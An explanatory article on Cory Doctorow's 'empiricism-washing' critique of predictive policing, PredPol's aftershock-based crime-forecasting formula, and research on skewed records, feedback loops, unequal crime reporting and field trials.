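# Predictive policing and "empiricism-washing": Cory Doctorow's argument and the PredPol case

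## What does Doctorow mean by "empiricism-washing"?

Predictive policing uses statistical models of past records to forecast crime. A police department loads its records into a program, and commanders use the forecast to decide where officers should patrol or whom they should watch. In *Predictive Policing Software Is More Accurate at Predicting Policing Than Predicting Crime*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, Edwards (2016) summed up the promise as knowing in advance where the next crime will happen, or even who will commit it. Place-based systems forecast locations, while person-based systems score individuals. Chicago's police, for example, had a "heat list" of people whom a model rated likely to be involved in a shooting.

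Police record a crime either because a member of the public reports it, as with most burglaries, or because an officer on patrol discovers it, as with most drug possession. Which crimes officers discover depends heavily on where they patrol, and much of the dispute over predictive policing stems from this.

PredPol was a place-based program sold by a Californian company of the same name, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The program used the type, place and time of past crimes from a department's own records to produce prediction boxes for each shift. These were squares of about 500 by 500 feet where officers were supposed to spend their patrol time. In *Who Benefits from the Crime?*, Benbouzid (2016) traced the algorithm to the work of a seismologist and attributed the company's success to marketing more than to predictive power. The marketing presented the product as scientific, and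 the company's media strategist, Zach Friend, called it "more like science fact" in an interview quoted in e-flux's *This Is a Story About Nerds and Cops*. In June 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, the company's marketing manager wrote that PredPol's founding aim had been to provide "less bias, more transparency, and more accountability", The Markup (2020) reported.

Cory Doctorow, a science fiction novelist and technology activist who for years co-edited the group blog Boing Boing, thinks the software did close to the opposite. He argues that a model trained on biased police records repeats the bias, which then looks objective because it is presented as data. He calls this change in appearance "empiricism-washing."

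### How the argument took shape

Doctorow made the argument well before he used the term "empiricism-washing". On 18 August 2016 he published *Predictive policing predicts police harassment, not crime* on Boing Boing, about Chicago's heat list. Researchers had found that the list did not significantly reduce anyone's chance of being shot, though the people on it were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Doctorow concluded that racist training data produces racist models, and that these models let institutions claim neutrality while carrying on as before. The civil liberties group Statewatch later quoted this conclusion.

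Three weeks later, Doctorow (2016) reviewed *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. He borrowed an example from Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that analyzes evidence of human rights abuses. In the example, someone trains an algorithm to predict height from weight, but uses only a third-grade class and lets any child who is self-conscious about weight skip the exercise. The model will predict that most people are about four feet tall. The problem is that the sample is bad and nobody corrects the model when it errs, not that the algorithm is flawed.

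Doctorow took up PredPol in October 2016, in Boing Boing's *Though crime happens everywhere, predictive policing tools send cops to poor/black neighborhoods*, after HRDAG simulated the company's algorithm on drug arrests in Oakland, California. He wrote that vendors sold such tools as a cure for police bias when the tools only gave it "a veneer of objective responsibility". He also complained about secrecy, because the researchers could run their test only after PredPol had published a version of its algorithm in a study. In February 2019, in Boing Boing's *Beyond GIGO* (short for "garbage in, garbage out"), he called the veneer one of "empirical respectability". He now argued that predictive policing was worse than ordinary garbage out, since officers receive the output as an order to continue the practices that spoiled the data.

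Doctorow used the word "empiricism-washing" in January 2020 in *Our Conservative AI Overlords Want Everything to Stay the Same*, an essay for the Los Angeles Review of Books. Policing is only one of the essay's examples. Its main idea, which Doctorow takes from the writer Molly Sauter, is that machine learning is conservative. After many messages containing "Hey darling", a phone will suggest "darling" after "Hey" even in a message ending the relationship. Similarly, a system used to predict whom the police should arrest will pick people like those they have already arrested. Doctorow then distinguishes police who round up the usual suspects on their own account from police who do it on an algorithm's instructions. The arrests may be identical, but in the algorithmic case, he writes, "empiricism-washing makes bias seem objective because bias has been quantified."

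Doctorow's column in Locus, a science fiction magazine, uses the term "empirical facewash", although writers often credit it as the source of "empiricism-washing". The column, *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results* (November 2020), describes algorithms for hiring, credit and bail that repeat old discrimination faster and with "a veneer of empirical facewash that provides plausible deniability". Doctorow used "empirical facewash" again on his blog, Pluralistic, in *Machine learning sucks at covid* (August 2021) and *Massive Predpol leak confirms that it drives racist policing* (December 2021). The December post says that he learned the phrase from Ball, at a presentation of HRDAG's policing study.

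Doctorow's 2020 essay doesn't name a source for the word "empiricism-washing", though it quotes Ball as saying that a predictive policing system "doesn't predict crime, it predicts policing". In July 2023, Doctorow attributed "empiricism washing" to Ball too, in Pluralistic's *The surprising truth about data-driven dictatorships*. Ball may have used both expressions, or Doctorow may have conflated them from memory. Either way, the idea owes a good deal to Ball, and Doctorow's essay put the word into circulation.

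### The steps of the argument

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Police records measure policing as well as crime. Officers find crime only where they look for it. Doctorow's most useful illustration, in the 2023 post, has nothing to do with race: apartment buildings produce more reports of domestic abuse than detached houses do, because neighbors hear it through the walls.
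2. A model trained on those records forecasts more of what is in them. If officers search only Black drivers, every weapon in the data will have come from a Black driver's car, and the forecast will point back to the same streets.
3. The forecast is a number, or a box on a map, and people take it to be neutral.
4. Anyone who gains from the bias can then deny it. Accused of unfair patrols, a department can answer that it is following the data.

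The claims about records and forecasts are statistical, and researchers can test them against other evidence about crime. The claims about neutrality and denial concern how people react to numbers, so they need a different kind of evidence. Either set of claims could be true without the other. For example, a biased forecast would not make policing seem neutral if every officer distrusted it, and people might still defer too much to a fair one. Doctorow supports the statistical claims with outside research, chiefly the Oakland simulation and, from 2021, journalists' analysis of millions of leaked PredPol forecasts. For the claims about authority, he relies mostly on sales talk and arguments he has seen online.

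He also gives two versions of the denial. In August 2021 he blamed "a mix of naive people and bad-faith 'experts'" for declaring the forecasts neutral. By December he was blaming the customers too: PredPol sold "confirmation bias as a service", much as consultancies sell powerful clients reports supporting what they already wanted to do. The second version is a stronger claim because it is about motive, and his argument doesn't need it. A police chief who buys the software in good faith, hoping to reduce bias, will get the same skewed forecast and the same ready answer to critics.

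The December post is at its best on what a buyer has to assume. Anyone who treats crime statistics as a fair guide to crime makes three presumptions:

- The statistics are objective, so that everyone reports crime at the same rate and the police investigate everyone at the same rate. Doctorow points out the circularity: the user assumes that the records have no racial bias and then offers the model's output as proof of it.
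- Undetected crimes happen in the same places as detected ones. If the police find a lot of crime in a poor neighborhood and little in a rich one, the crime they missed must be in the poor neighborhood too.
- Every recorded crime was a crime. Doctorow thinks some were not, and has in mind pretextual stops that end in a guilty plea because a prosecutor threatened a long sentence.

These presumptions are weaker for some offences than for others. All three look weak for drug possession. For a burglary that a householder phones in, the third is close to harmless, and the remaining issue is which householders bother to call the police. Doctorow seldom draws this distinction. Nearly all his examples are searches and stops, which suit his case best.

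### "Math can't be racist"

Doctorow's usual evidence that people treat algorithms as neutral is the reaction to a speech by Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. On Martin Luther King Day in 2019, she described algorithms as racially biased, and many people found the idea ridiculous. Doctorow presents their reasoning as a syllogism: racism is an opinion, math can't have opinions, therefore math can't be racist.

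Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offences a year. Officers patrol the north side heavily and detect 40 of them; on the south side they detect 10. Any rule that ranks neighborhoods by recorded offences will put the north side ahead by four to one. The arithmetic is correct and involves no opinion about anybody, but the ranking is wrong because the real figures are equal. Even if only a person can be racist, and the syllogism is sound in that sense, the north side still gets four times the attention for the same amount of crime. The error is hard to correct because doing so requires the two detection rates, which police records do not contain.

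The episode shows that some people reject the very idea of a biased algorithm, but not whether police chiefs, judges and city councils thought the same way.

### Data and priorities

Doctorow does not oppose measurement, and he uses drug classification to show this. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the committee that advised the British government on the subject. In *Qualia*, Doctorow (2021) says that Nutt asked a panel of experts to score each drug for the harm it does to users, to their families and to society. Some drugs rated as very dangerous, and others as not very dangerous, however the three harms were weighted. The ratings of the rest depended on the weights. Nutt therefore asked Parliament which harms it most wanted to prevent, and offered to say where the drugs belonged once it had decided.

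Choosing the weights is a political decision that no amount of data can settle. Once someone has chosen them, the classification can be determined empirically. In the 2020 essay, Doctorow accuses technocrats of skipping the choice by saying that the data doesn't lie and presenting a policy as though it followed from evidence alone.

"Empiricism-washing" therefore covers two faults. One is treating a skewed measurement, such as the arrest records, as accurate. The other is treating a choice of goal as a finding. Better records would fix only the first. A city with a perfect map of all its crime would still have to decide whether burglary matters more than drug possession, how many stops of innocent people it will accept, and whether to send a patrol at all.

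In a talk whose transcript comes from the RSA (2025), a British society for social reform, O'Neil illustrates the point about goals with the meals she cooks for her children. Because she has the power, she decides that a meal succeeds if they eat vegetables. The children would define success differently, and over months their definition would lead to very different meals. She responds to people who say that algorithms make things objective by saying that "algorithms make things work for the builders of algorithms".

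### Related terms

Several critics used similar terms in the same years. Fred Benenson, formerly vice president of data at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter, is most associated with "mathwashing"; Benenson's website lists an interview on it from 2016. According to a definition quoted by the blog Zona-M (2020), many people wrongly assume that an algorithm is neutral because it involves math, and organizations hide behind this misconception to avoid responsibility. Mathwashing can thus begin as an honest mistake. The term concerns the method, so it applies even to a formula that uses no data, whereas Ball's "empirical facewash" concerns evidence and would apply to a plain table of arrest counts with no modeling. Ball's contribution is also more technical, since Ball identifies what the data are evidence of. According to Grossman (2017), in *The ghost in the machine*, HRDAG's work showed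 that predictive policing finds patterns in police records, not in the occurrence of crime. Defense lawyers use another variant, "tech-wash", which appears in the full title of a report by Sabelli, Wayne and colleagues (2021), *Garbage In, Gospel Out*.

O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction* focuses more on harm than on appearances. It defines a "weapon of math destruction" as a mathematical model with three characteristics: opacity, scale and damage. Opacity matters most to Doctorow's argument. If the people affected by a model cannot see or understand it, they cannot show that its number is wrong, so the number keeps its authority by default. Doctorow called PredPol "a classic weapon of math destruction" in 2016, though his reason was that patrols generate the records that justify more patrols.

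### The claim about understanding

In his Locus column of November 2020, Doctorow goes further from the same starting point. He writes that machine learning is statistical inference without theory, which finds correlations but does not identify causes, and so cannot detect its own mistakes. He concludes that gradual improvements in statistical inference will never produce understanding. He compares this to blacksmiths, who could hammer out something close to a piston but needed casting and machining, rather than better hammering, to make a reliable engine.

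The argument about bias does not depend on whether the software understands its data. PredPol lacked information about offences that nobody had recorded, and a brilliant human analyst with only the same records would have the same problem. A clerk who ranks city blocks by last year's arrests, without machine learning, will also reproduce the skew. Understanding helps with the remedy, because an analyst who knows how arrest records come about will look for other data, such as a survey of drug use, but understanding alone does not supply the missing offences.

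This is fortunate for Doctorow, because his claim about machine learning has aged much worse than his claim about policing. By late 2026, systems descended from the statistical methods he was describing had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they routinely finished programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day. One can still deny that this is understanding. Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026), a review of Doctorow's latest book, calls language models astonishing and says they aren't "thinking" about anything. Doctorow could reply the same way, since his column allows that inference may approximate comprehension without amounting to it. But his claim would then imply little about what the machines will be able to do, and in 2020 he seemed to be saying a good deal about that.

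Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, quotes Doctorow as still saying that all AI does is "calculate the most probable word to go next". Miessler objects that this misses what the technology is and where it is going.

Doctorow's main subject has moved from policing to work. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, he introduced his September 2025 Locus column as an attempt to explain why some people love working with AI and others find it hellish. In automation theory, a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who has to assist the machine. The column grew into a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, in June 2026. Introducing a podcast interview about the book, Rozenshtein, Klonick and colleagues (2026) say it is concerned more with the investment bubble and new arrangements of work than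 with what the technology can or can't do. Jane, in *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI*, reports that he considers AI useful and doesn't expect mass unemployment.

Doctorow ended his 2020 essay on predictive policing by saying that what a technology does matters less than "who it is doing it for and who it is doing it to". The book's blurb, which Progressive Geographies (2026) reprints, opens with nearly the same words. The blurb's examples of reverse centaurs are delivery drivers, warehouse packers and programmers. A patrol officer who spends a shift driving to the boxes on a PredPol map would fit the description too.

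## How can a model trained on police records reproduce bias?

Outsiders can check the statistical half of Doctorow's argument because PredPol's formula is public. Mohler, Short and colleagues, in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, set it out when they reported a trial in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The program divides a city into boxes and, for each box n, estimates the rate at which crimes are occurring at time t:

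λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω·exp(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The first term, μₙ, is the box's background rate, which the program estimates from the past 365 days of records. The sum runs over every earlier recorded crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. Every crime adds a boost to the rate that starts at θω and decays at a speed set by ω. The boost adds up to θ over time, which is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly triggers. Seismologists use the same form to model earthquakes and their aftershocks. Applied to crime, it reflects the idea that burglars return to streets where they have succeeded and that one gang shooting leads to another.

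Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded PredPol and worked on the trial, gives some illustrative values in *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing*. Suppose a quiet box has a background rate of 0.5 crimes a day, θ is 0.6 and ω is 5 per day. A recorded crime immediately raises the rate to 3.5 a day. If no other crime is recorded, the rate falls to about 1.6 after five hours and 0.52 after a day.

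The program has no data on which crimes are aftershocks, so it gives each recorded crime a probability of being one. It then re-estimates μ, θ and ω from those probabilities, and repeats the two steps until the values settle. Finally, it ranks the boxes. In the trial, officers received a map of the top 20.

The formula does not use race, income or the names of suspects, so any racial bias has to come from the records or from the choice of which crimes to forecast. The formula also has no term for police activity, so a crime that an officer found because the forecast sent a patrol there counts as much as one that a resident phoned in.

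### Drug records in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, the HRDAG study that Doctorow relied on, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied this formula to police records that they had reason to think were badly skewed. To show any skew, they needed a measure of drug crime that did not come from the police, and no city has a complete list of its crimes. They estimated how many drug users lived in each square of Oakland by combining a synthetic population, built to match the city's demographics, with the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health.

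Drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and poor. These areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the rest of the city, but estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland and varied mainly with population density.

Lum and Isaac then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. It mostly flagged squares that were already overrepresented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although drug use was about the same in every group, according to the survey. The simulated patrols left the records unchanged, so the skewed records produced this disparity without any feedback.

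In a second run, Lum and Isaac added feedback by raising the number of recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm would have sent police, and including the extra crimes in the data for later forecasts. The gap in predicted crime between targeted squares and others grew wider than in the first run. The 20% was an assumption, so the run shows the direction of the effect but is little evidence of its size in a real city.

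Critics of Lum and Isaac's study replied that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) note in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* that the company said it used neither drug offences nor arrests. According to The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson called the study "hypothetical" for this reason and because Oakland did not use the software. Lum and Isaac responded in the same article.

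Lum gave the fullest answer in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*. She wrote that the researchers chose drug crimes because health surveys provide an outside check on police records, which is not available for most crimes. She also said that any reasonable model would have produced similar forecasts from the same records, so the study was not a criticism of PredPol in particular. The data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest, and the magazine article had simplified the description.

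This answer defends the general point but concedes the specific one. A formula that reproduces the skew in its data will do little harm if that skew is small. Drug possession is close to the worst case, and the Oakland study doesn't show how large the skew is for burglary.

The other objection is that the comparison with the map of drug use assumes that drug users commit their drug crimes where they live, as HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016) acknowledges. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, not dealing. Home address is a doubtful guide for the remaining third or so, and police are more likely to see drug use that happens on the street. But home address would have to be a very poor proxy to account for a 200-fold gap. Lum also pointed out that the feedback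 result doesn't depend on the map.

### How much skew does it take?

Brantingham asked how much bias the formula can absorb. An officer prejudiced against a burglary victim may record the burglary as vandalism, which removes it from the burglary forecast and lowers the estimated risk of the place. An officer prejudiced against a suspect may record a trespass as a burglary, which raises the estimated risk. Because the police learn of most property crime from victims, Brantingham expects the first error to be much more common. Prejudice would then take patrols away from a minority neighborhood, which is the opposite of what Doctorow's examples suggest.

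Brantingham simulated a series of 620 crimes, deleted between 2% and 20% of them at random, and refitted the model. The estimated background rate fell as the deletions increased, but the change mostly stayed within the range that chance alone produces, up to deletions of about 20%. Added crimes had a detectable effect once they exceeded about 5% of the total.

The comparison with chance is less reassuring than it looks, because chance moves a box up one month and down the next, while consistently omitting one in ten burglaries from the same neighborhood lowers the ranking of its boxes every month. Brantingham concedes that boxes near the cutoff are vulnerable, since a small change is enough to move a box from 21st place to 20th and onto the map. He also calls the random deletions unrealistic because real bias may affect clusters of crimes.

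### Feedback as a drawing of balls from an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a mathematical model to work out the effects of feedback. In the model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn holds balls of two colors, one color for each area. Each morning someone draws a ball, the officer patrols the matching area, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that color goes in too. The mix of colors is the forecast, and it also determines how often the officer patrols each area.

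Ensign and colleagues generously assume that officers on patrol find crime at exactly the true rate, without prejudice. They count a result as correct if each area's share of patrols matches its share of crime, though a city might prefer a different goal.

When the true rates are equal, the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls. The two neighborhoods from earlier each have 100 drug offences, but the records show 40 in the north and 10 in the south. The north side will therefore end up with 80% of the patrols on average. The feedback prevents new records from moving that average toward 50%, though it doesn't make the original skew worse on average.

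Even a small difference in the rates eventually sends practically every patrol to one area. If an officer's visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in the first area and 11% of the time in the second, the patrols end up in the second, whatever the initial records. The balls grow like money in two savings accounts, one paying 10% and the other 11%, where the second account eventually holds practically all the money.

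PredPol's ranking can produce the same concentration even without feedback. If police had one patrol to assign and knew both rates exactly, a rule that picks the top box would still send the patrol to the 11% area every day. Some of what people call runaway feedback is therefore the result of ranking places and patrolling only the top of the list. Feedback also creates records in which the neglected area seems to have almost no crime, so nobody looking at them would see a reason to go back.

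Police databases also contain incidents that the public reports, and these keep arriving from both areas wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues derived a formula for the first area's long-run share of patrols in this mixed case:

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ]

Here λ* is the correct share, and κ is the ratio of the steadying effect of reports to the pull of feedback. The numerator is the two areas' combined rate of reported incidents, times the weight that reports carry in the data. The denominator is the difference between the areas' rates of discovered incidents, times the weight that discovered incidents carry. If both kinds of incident have equal weight and track true crime, κ is the sum of the two crime rates divided by their difference.

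- With rates of 10% and 11%, κ = 0.21/0.01 = 21 and λ* = 0.10/0.21 = 0.476. So x* = 11 − √(121 − 10) = 11 − 10.536 = 0.464. The first area gets 46.4% of patrols instead of 47.6%.
- With rates of 10% and 30%, κ = 0.40/0.20 = 2 and λ* = 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. So x* = 1.5 − √(2.25 − 0.5) = 1.5 − 1.323 = 0.177. The first area gets 17.7% instead of 25%.

The error in the first case is too small to notice. In the second, the quieter area loses almost 30% of its proper share. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error grows as the areas become less alike, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

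How much this matters in practice depends on what share of incidents the police discover themselves. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses make roughly 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene make roughly 6%. If discovered incidents have a weight of 6% instead of 50% in the second example, the formula gives the quieter area 24.4% of patrols, close to the correct 25%. The loop may therefore be weak for ordinary property crime, but for drugs it could be nearly as strong as in the version with no public reports.

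Defenders of the software add that patrols are meant to deter crime. If they do, flagged boxes will produce fewer records, which will partly counteract the feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues describe a Pittsburgh experiment in which 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots led to four arrests, while serious violent crime fell. Patrols can generate records without arrests, but these are unlikely to have added many. Neither the urn model nor the Oakland simulation accounts for deterrence.

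Ensign and colleagues also applied their urn model to Oakland data. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents, 609, with a randomly chosen area that had 7, a ratio of 87 to 1. The ratio of estimated drug use was only about 1.6 to 1, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. When the only data added were incidents that police discovered, the urn model assigned every patrol to the first area. When they used PredPol's own model instead, the shares swung widely from one simulated year to the next and did not settle at the correct level. Including incidents reported by the public did not fix the problem.

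Conventional crime maps can also produce feedback, so a city that dropped predictive software and went back to maps would not have escaped it. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore using PredPol's formula and two versions of conventional hot-spot mapping. Each officer in a neighborhood had a 50% chance of detecting a given crime, so two officers together had a 75% chance. Across eight combinations of crime type, number of officers and use of public reports, PredPol was the most accurate method in seven, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average police shares of Black and White neighborhoods. But the inequality of patrols among individual neighborhoods grew in all eight combinations under PredPol, in six under one kind of map and in three under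 the other.

In Baltimore, PredPol's patrols shifted toward Black neighborhoods when the data included only aggravated assaults, but toward White ones in most settings when it included all recorded crime. Semsar and colleagues treated the city's records as a complete list of its crimes and gave every crime the same 40% chance of being reported by the public. Differences in reporting therefore cannot explain the shifts, but feedback combined with real changes in crime over the year can.

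### The repair

Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding discovered incidents in proportion to how often police patrol the area where they found them. If officers spend 90% of their days in one area and 10% in another, the department discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first and 10% of those they discover in the second. If the two areas have equal crime, officers discover nine times as many incidents in the first, but after the discards both areas contribute equally to the data (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9). When the data also include public reports, the full version of the method gives more weight to reports from the area that got no patrol that day.

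A department could apply this filter without modifying the software, because the filter changes only the input. In the simulations, PredPol's corrected forecasts stayed around the true ratio but remained noisy.

The repair depends on the strong assumption that officers' discoveries and the public's reports both track true crime. If officers search people more readily in one area than in the other, adjusting for the number of visits will not remove the resulting difference in discoveries. If residents of one area report half as large a share of their burglaries as residents of the other, the filter will not correct the gap. Ensign and colleagues say that their solution might stop working if the assumption fails.

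### When victims don't call

Police records capture some crimes more fully than others. Akpinar and colleagues cite US survey figures for 2018 in which victims reported 63% of robberies to the police but only 38% of simple assaults and 25% of rapes and sexual assaults. Such differences between types of crime would do little harm to a map of one type, but differences between places do more. Akpinar and colleagues found unusually detailed data on reporting by place in Bogotá, where the chamber of commerce surveys about 10,000 people across 19 districts. The share of victims who went to the police ranged from 13% to 33%, depending on the district.

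The researchers used the survey to simulate six years of crime, then trained a model much like PredPol's on only the crimes that were reported. The model picked 50 hot spots a day from a grid of one-kilometer squares. There were no arrests in the data and no feedback from patrols.

In Usaquén, 18% of residents were victims of crime in half a year, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims reported it, the lowest rate. In Kennedy, 13% of residents were victims and 28% of them reported it. Police therefore received about 2.3 reports per 100 residents in Usaquén and 3.6 in Kennedy, which made Kennedy appear to have more crime. The model found only 20.4% as many hot spots in Usaquén as it should have, and 126.1% as many in Kennedy. A square in Rafael Uribe Uribe, another district with low reporting, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as one in Kennedy to be marked as a hot spot.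 A simple moving average produced about the same results, so the aftershock formula did not cause the bias.

The obvious correction, dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth. But it often picked the wrong squares, because it scaled up the forecasts for every square in a district by the same factor. A proper correction would need a separate survey in each of hundreds of small areas.

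Poor or minority neighborhoods do not necessarily report a smaller share of crimes. Akpinar and colleagues cite research in which assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, at 44%, and Brantingham notes that white Americans underreport crime more than Black or Latino Americans do. Where Black victims report at higher rates, a model trained on honest victim reports could send a Black neighborhood more patrols than its share of crime warrants. The same model would send too few to neighborhoods where residents have given up on the police.

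More recent work also finds that the effect depends on where records are missing. Jiang, Liberatore and Preece (2026), in *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing*, trained a neural network on Chicago crime records from 2022 to 2024 and deleted records from neighborhoods chosen by their ethnic makeup. Deleting records where one group was the majority generally lowered that group's share of false alarms and raised its share of missed crimes. The shifts were largest for Black residents. Jiang and colleagues had to measure errors against the existing records, which are incomplete, and they deleted records at random within each neighborhood. The experiment therefore shows how sensitive a model is to gaps, but not how large Chicago's real gaps are.

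*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting profile with those of similar areas and picks out unusual ones for an audit. It does not try to correct the records. An unusual profile does not show whether any crime is missing from them, or how much.

### Three meanings of "biased data"

People who say PredPol ran on biased data could mean any of three things, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

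- Skewed starting records are the legacy of past patrols and past decisions about what to write down. They exist before anyone installs the software. Finding them takes an outside measure of crime, such as the drug survey in Oakland.
- The feedback loop begins once forecasts direct patrols, and it can distort records that were accurate on the first day. It needs discovered incidents to keep going. A department can weaken it by filtering those incidents or break it by leaving them out.
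- Unequal reporting comes from the public. It would remain if every officer were fair and no forecast ever influenced a patrol, and leaving out discovered incidents would only make the forecast depend on it more.

PredPol's defenders usually answered the charge of bias by saying that the company used victims' reports of property crime, not arrests. This is a good response to the concern about feedback and a partial response to the concern about starting records. It doesn't address unequal reporting, which affects the victims' reports themselves.

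## What did tests of PredPol find?

Tests of PredPol measured different things. Its founders compared its forecasts with those of human analysts and reported that PredPol's caught about twice as much crime. Journalists checked how often its forecasts in one city came true and found that fewer than 1% did. These findings can both be right, because PredPol's forecasts could catch more crime than the analysts' and still rarely come true. Other researchers studied who lived in the places that the software picked.

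The results are also old. The first trial began in 2011, the leaked forecasts cover 2018 to 2021, and the company, by then called Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* reported that SoundThinking, another police technology company, was taking over Geolitica's customers and had hired its engineers, but did not buy its forecasting code.

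### The algorithm against human analysts

Mohler and colleagues ran their Los Angeles trial in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, a crime analyst and the algorithm separately chose 20 boxes per shift, and a random draw decided which map the officers got. The two maps looked alike, and neither officers nor commanders knew which method had produced the one in use. The trial covered 510 days, excluding days when an analyst was absent. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

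Patrols may deter the crime that a map predicts, so the researchers measured accuracy on maps that officers never received. In the Southwest division, 4.7% of the target crimes occurred inside the algorithm's boxes and 2.1% inside the analyst's. Boxes placed at random would have contained 1.0%. In two districts of Kent, the algorithm's boxes contained 9.8% and 6.8% of crimes, compared with 6.8% and 4.0% for the analyst's. Across the three places, the algorithm's boxes contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as the analyst's.

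The analysts were a weak comparison, since in all three places their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a simple map of the past week's crimes. Depending on the area, between 8% and 19% of their boxes were in places that had no crime during the trial. The algorithm used a full year of records, but the trial did not compare it with a simple map of the same year's crimes. Some of its advantage may therefore have come from the longer record rather than the aftershock formula.

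The effect on crime is less certain. Mohler and colleagues estimated how much daily crime fell as officers spent more time in the boxes. At average patrol levels, patrols using the algorithm's maps were associated with a 7.4% drop in crime, and patrols using the analysts' maps with a 3.5% drop. The estimated reduction per 1,000 minutes of patrol was 0.98 crimes (standard error 0.43) with the algorithm's maps and 0.47 crimes (standard error 0.51) with the analysts'. The difference of 0.51 crimes is smaller than its standard error of about 0.67, so the trial did not establish that the algorithm's maps prevented more crime than the analysts'.

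Even the 7.4% is open to question. The random draw decided which map officers got, but not how long they spent in the boxes. They went there when they had time between calls, and they would have had less time on days with a lot of crime. Some of the apparent drop may therefore reflect officers patrolling the boxes less when crime was high.

In 2018, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analyzed arrests from the trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*. They found no significant difference between algorithm days and analyst days in the shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested, either across whole divisions or inside the boxes. The total number of arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly.

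But inside the boxes, officers made about twice as many arrests on algorithm days. Brantingham and colleagues attribute this to more crime in the algorithm's boxes. In Southwest, arrests per recorded crime were 10.7% in the algorithm's boxes and 10.3% in the analysts' boxes. The corresponding rates were 5.6% and 7.0% in North Hollywood, and 8.5% and 14.9% in Foothill. Only the Foothill difference was statistically significant.

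Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol, as they disclose in the paper. They also acknowledge that the study can't show whether arrests in Los Angeles were biased to begin with, only that the algorithm did not detectably change the racial mix of those arrested, and that it has no data on stops and searches. Los Angeles police made about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6% of them ended in arrest, so a good deal could have changed in the other contacts without appearing in the results.

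The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop. In Southwest, 97% of the algorithm's boxes reappeared the next day and 62% were still there a month later, compared with 27% and 3% of the analyst's, so over a year the algorithm would have sent officers back to the same blocks far more often. But the trial switched between the two maps from day to day, and arrests and crime reports under both went into the same police records, so any skew that built up over months would have affected both sides of the comparison.

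### The forecasts against the population

PredPol's founders also worked on a study that found large racial disparities. In 2018, Mohler, Raje and colleagues, in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, trained a model on Indianapolis crime records from 2012 and had it pick 50 boxes for each day of 2013. They then calculated how much patrol each racial group would receive per person, assuming that every box got the same amount. For a group m, this is

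pₘ = (average number of group m living in the day's boxes) / (number of group m living in the city)

For aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft, Hispanic residents would have received two to four times as much patrol per person as White residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. Victims usually report these crimes.

Training normally selects the settings that make the past crimes most probable. The proposed correction subtracts a penalty, χ·Σ(pₘ − pₘ′)², where the sum adds up the squared differences in patrol between every pair of groups. A larger χ trades more accuracy for more equal patrols. With a high χ, patrols were nearly equal, except that Black and Hispanic residents still received 20% to 35% more patrol for assault and burglary. The uncorrected model scored 30% to 250% higher on accuracy, but the corrected one still did at least six times better than chance.

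These figures come from the Indianapolis model, which estimated each box's background risk partly from census counts of racial groups. PredPol said that its software used no racial data, so the figures do not describe its own product. They also do not show bias in Doctorow's sense. Mohler and colleagues write that if biased arrests had inflated the crime rate in minority areas, the correction would remove a distortion, but if more people there were victims of crime, it would take protection away from them. They did not investigate which was true of Indianapolis.

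PredPol did not adopt the correction. Its chief executive, Brian MacDonald, told The Markup that the correction would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates." He said the company had not shared the study with police departments because it was academic work done independently of PredPol, although two of its five authors sat on the company's board. His argument about protection is reasonable if the records reflect victimization accurately, but nobody had established that they did.

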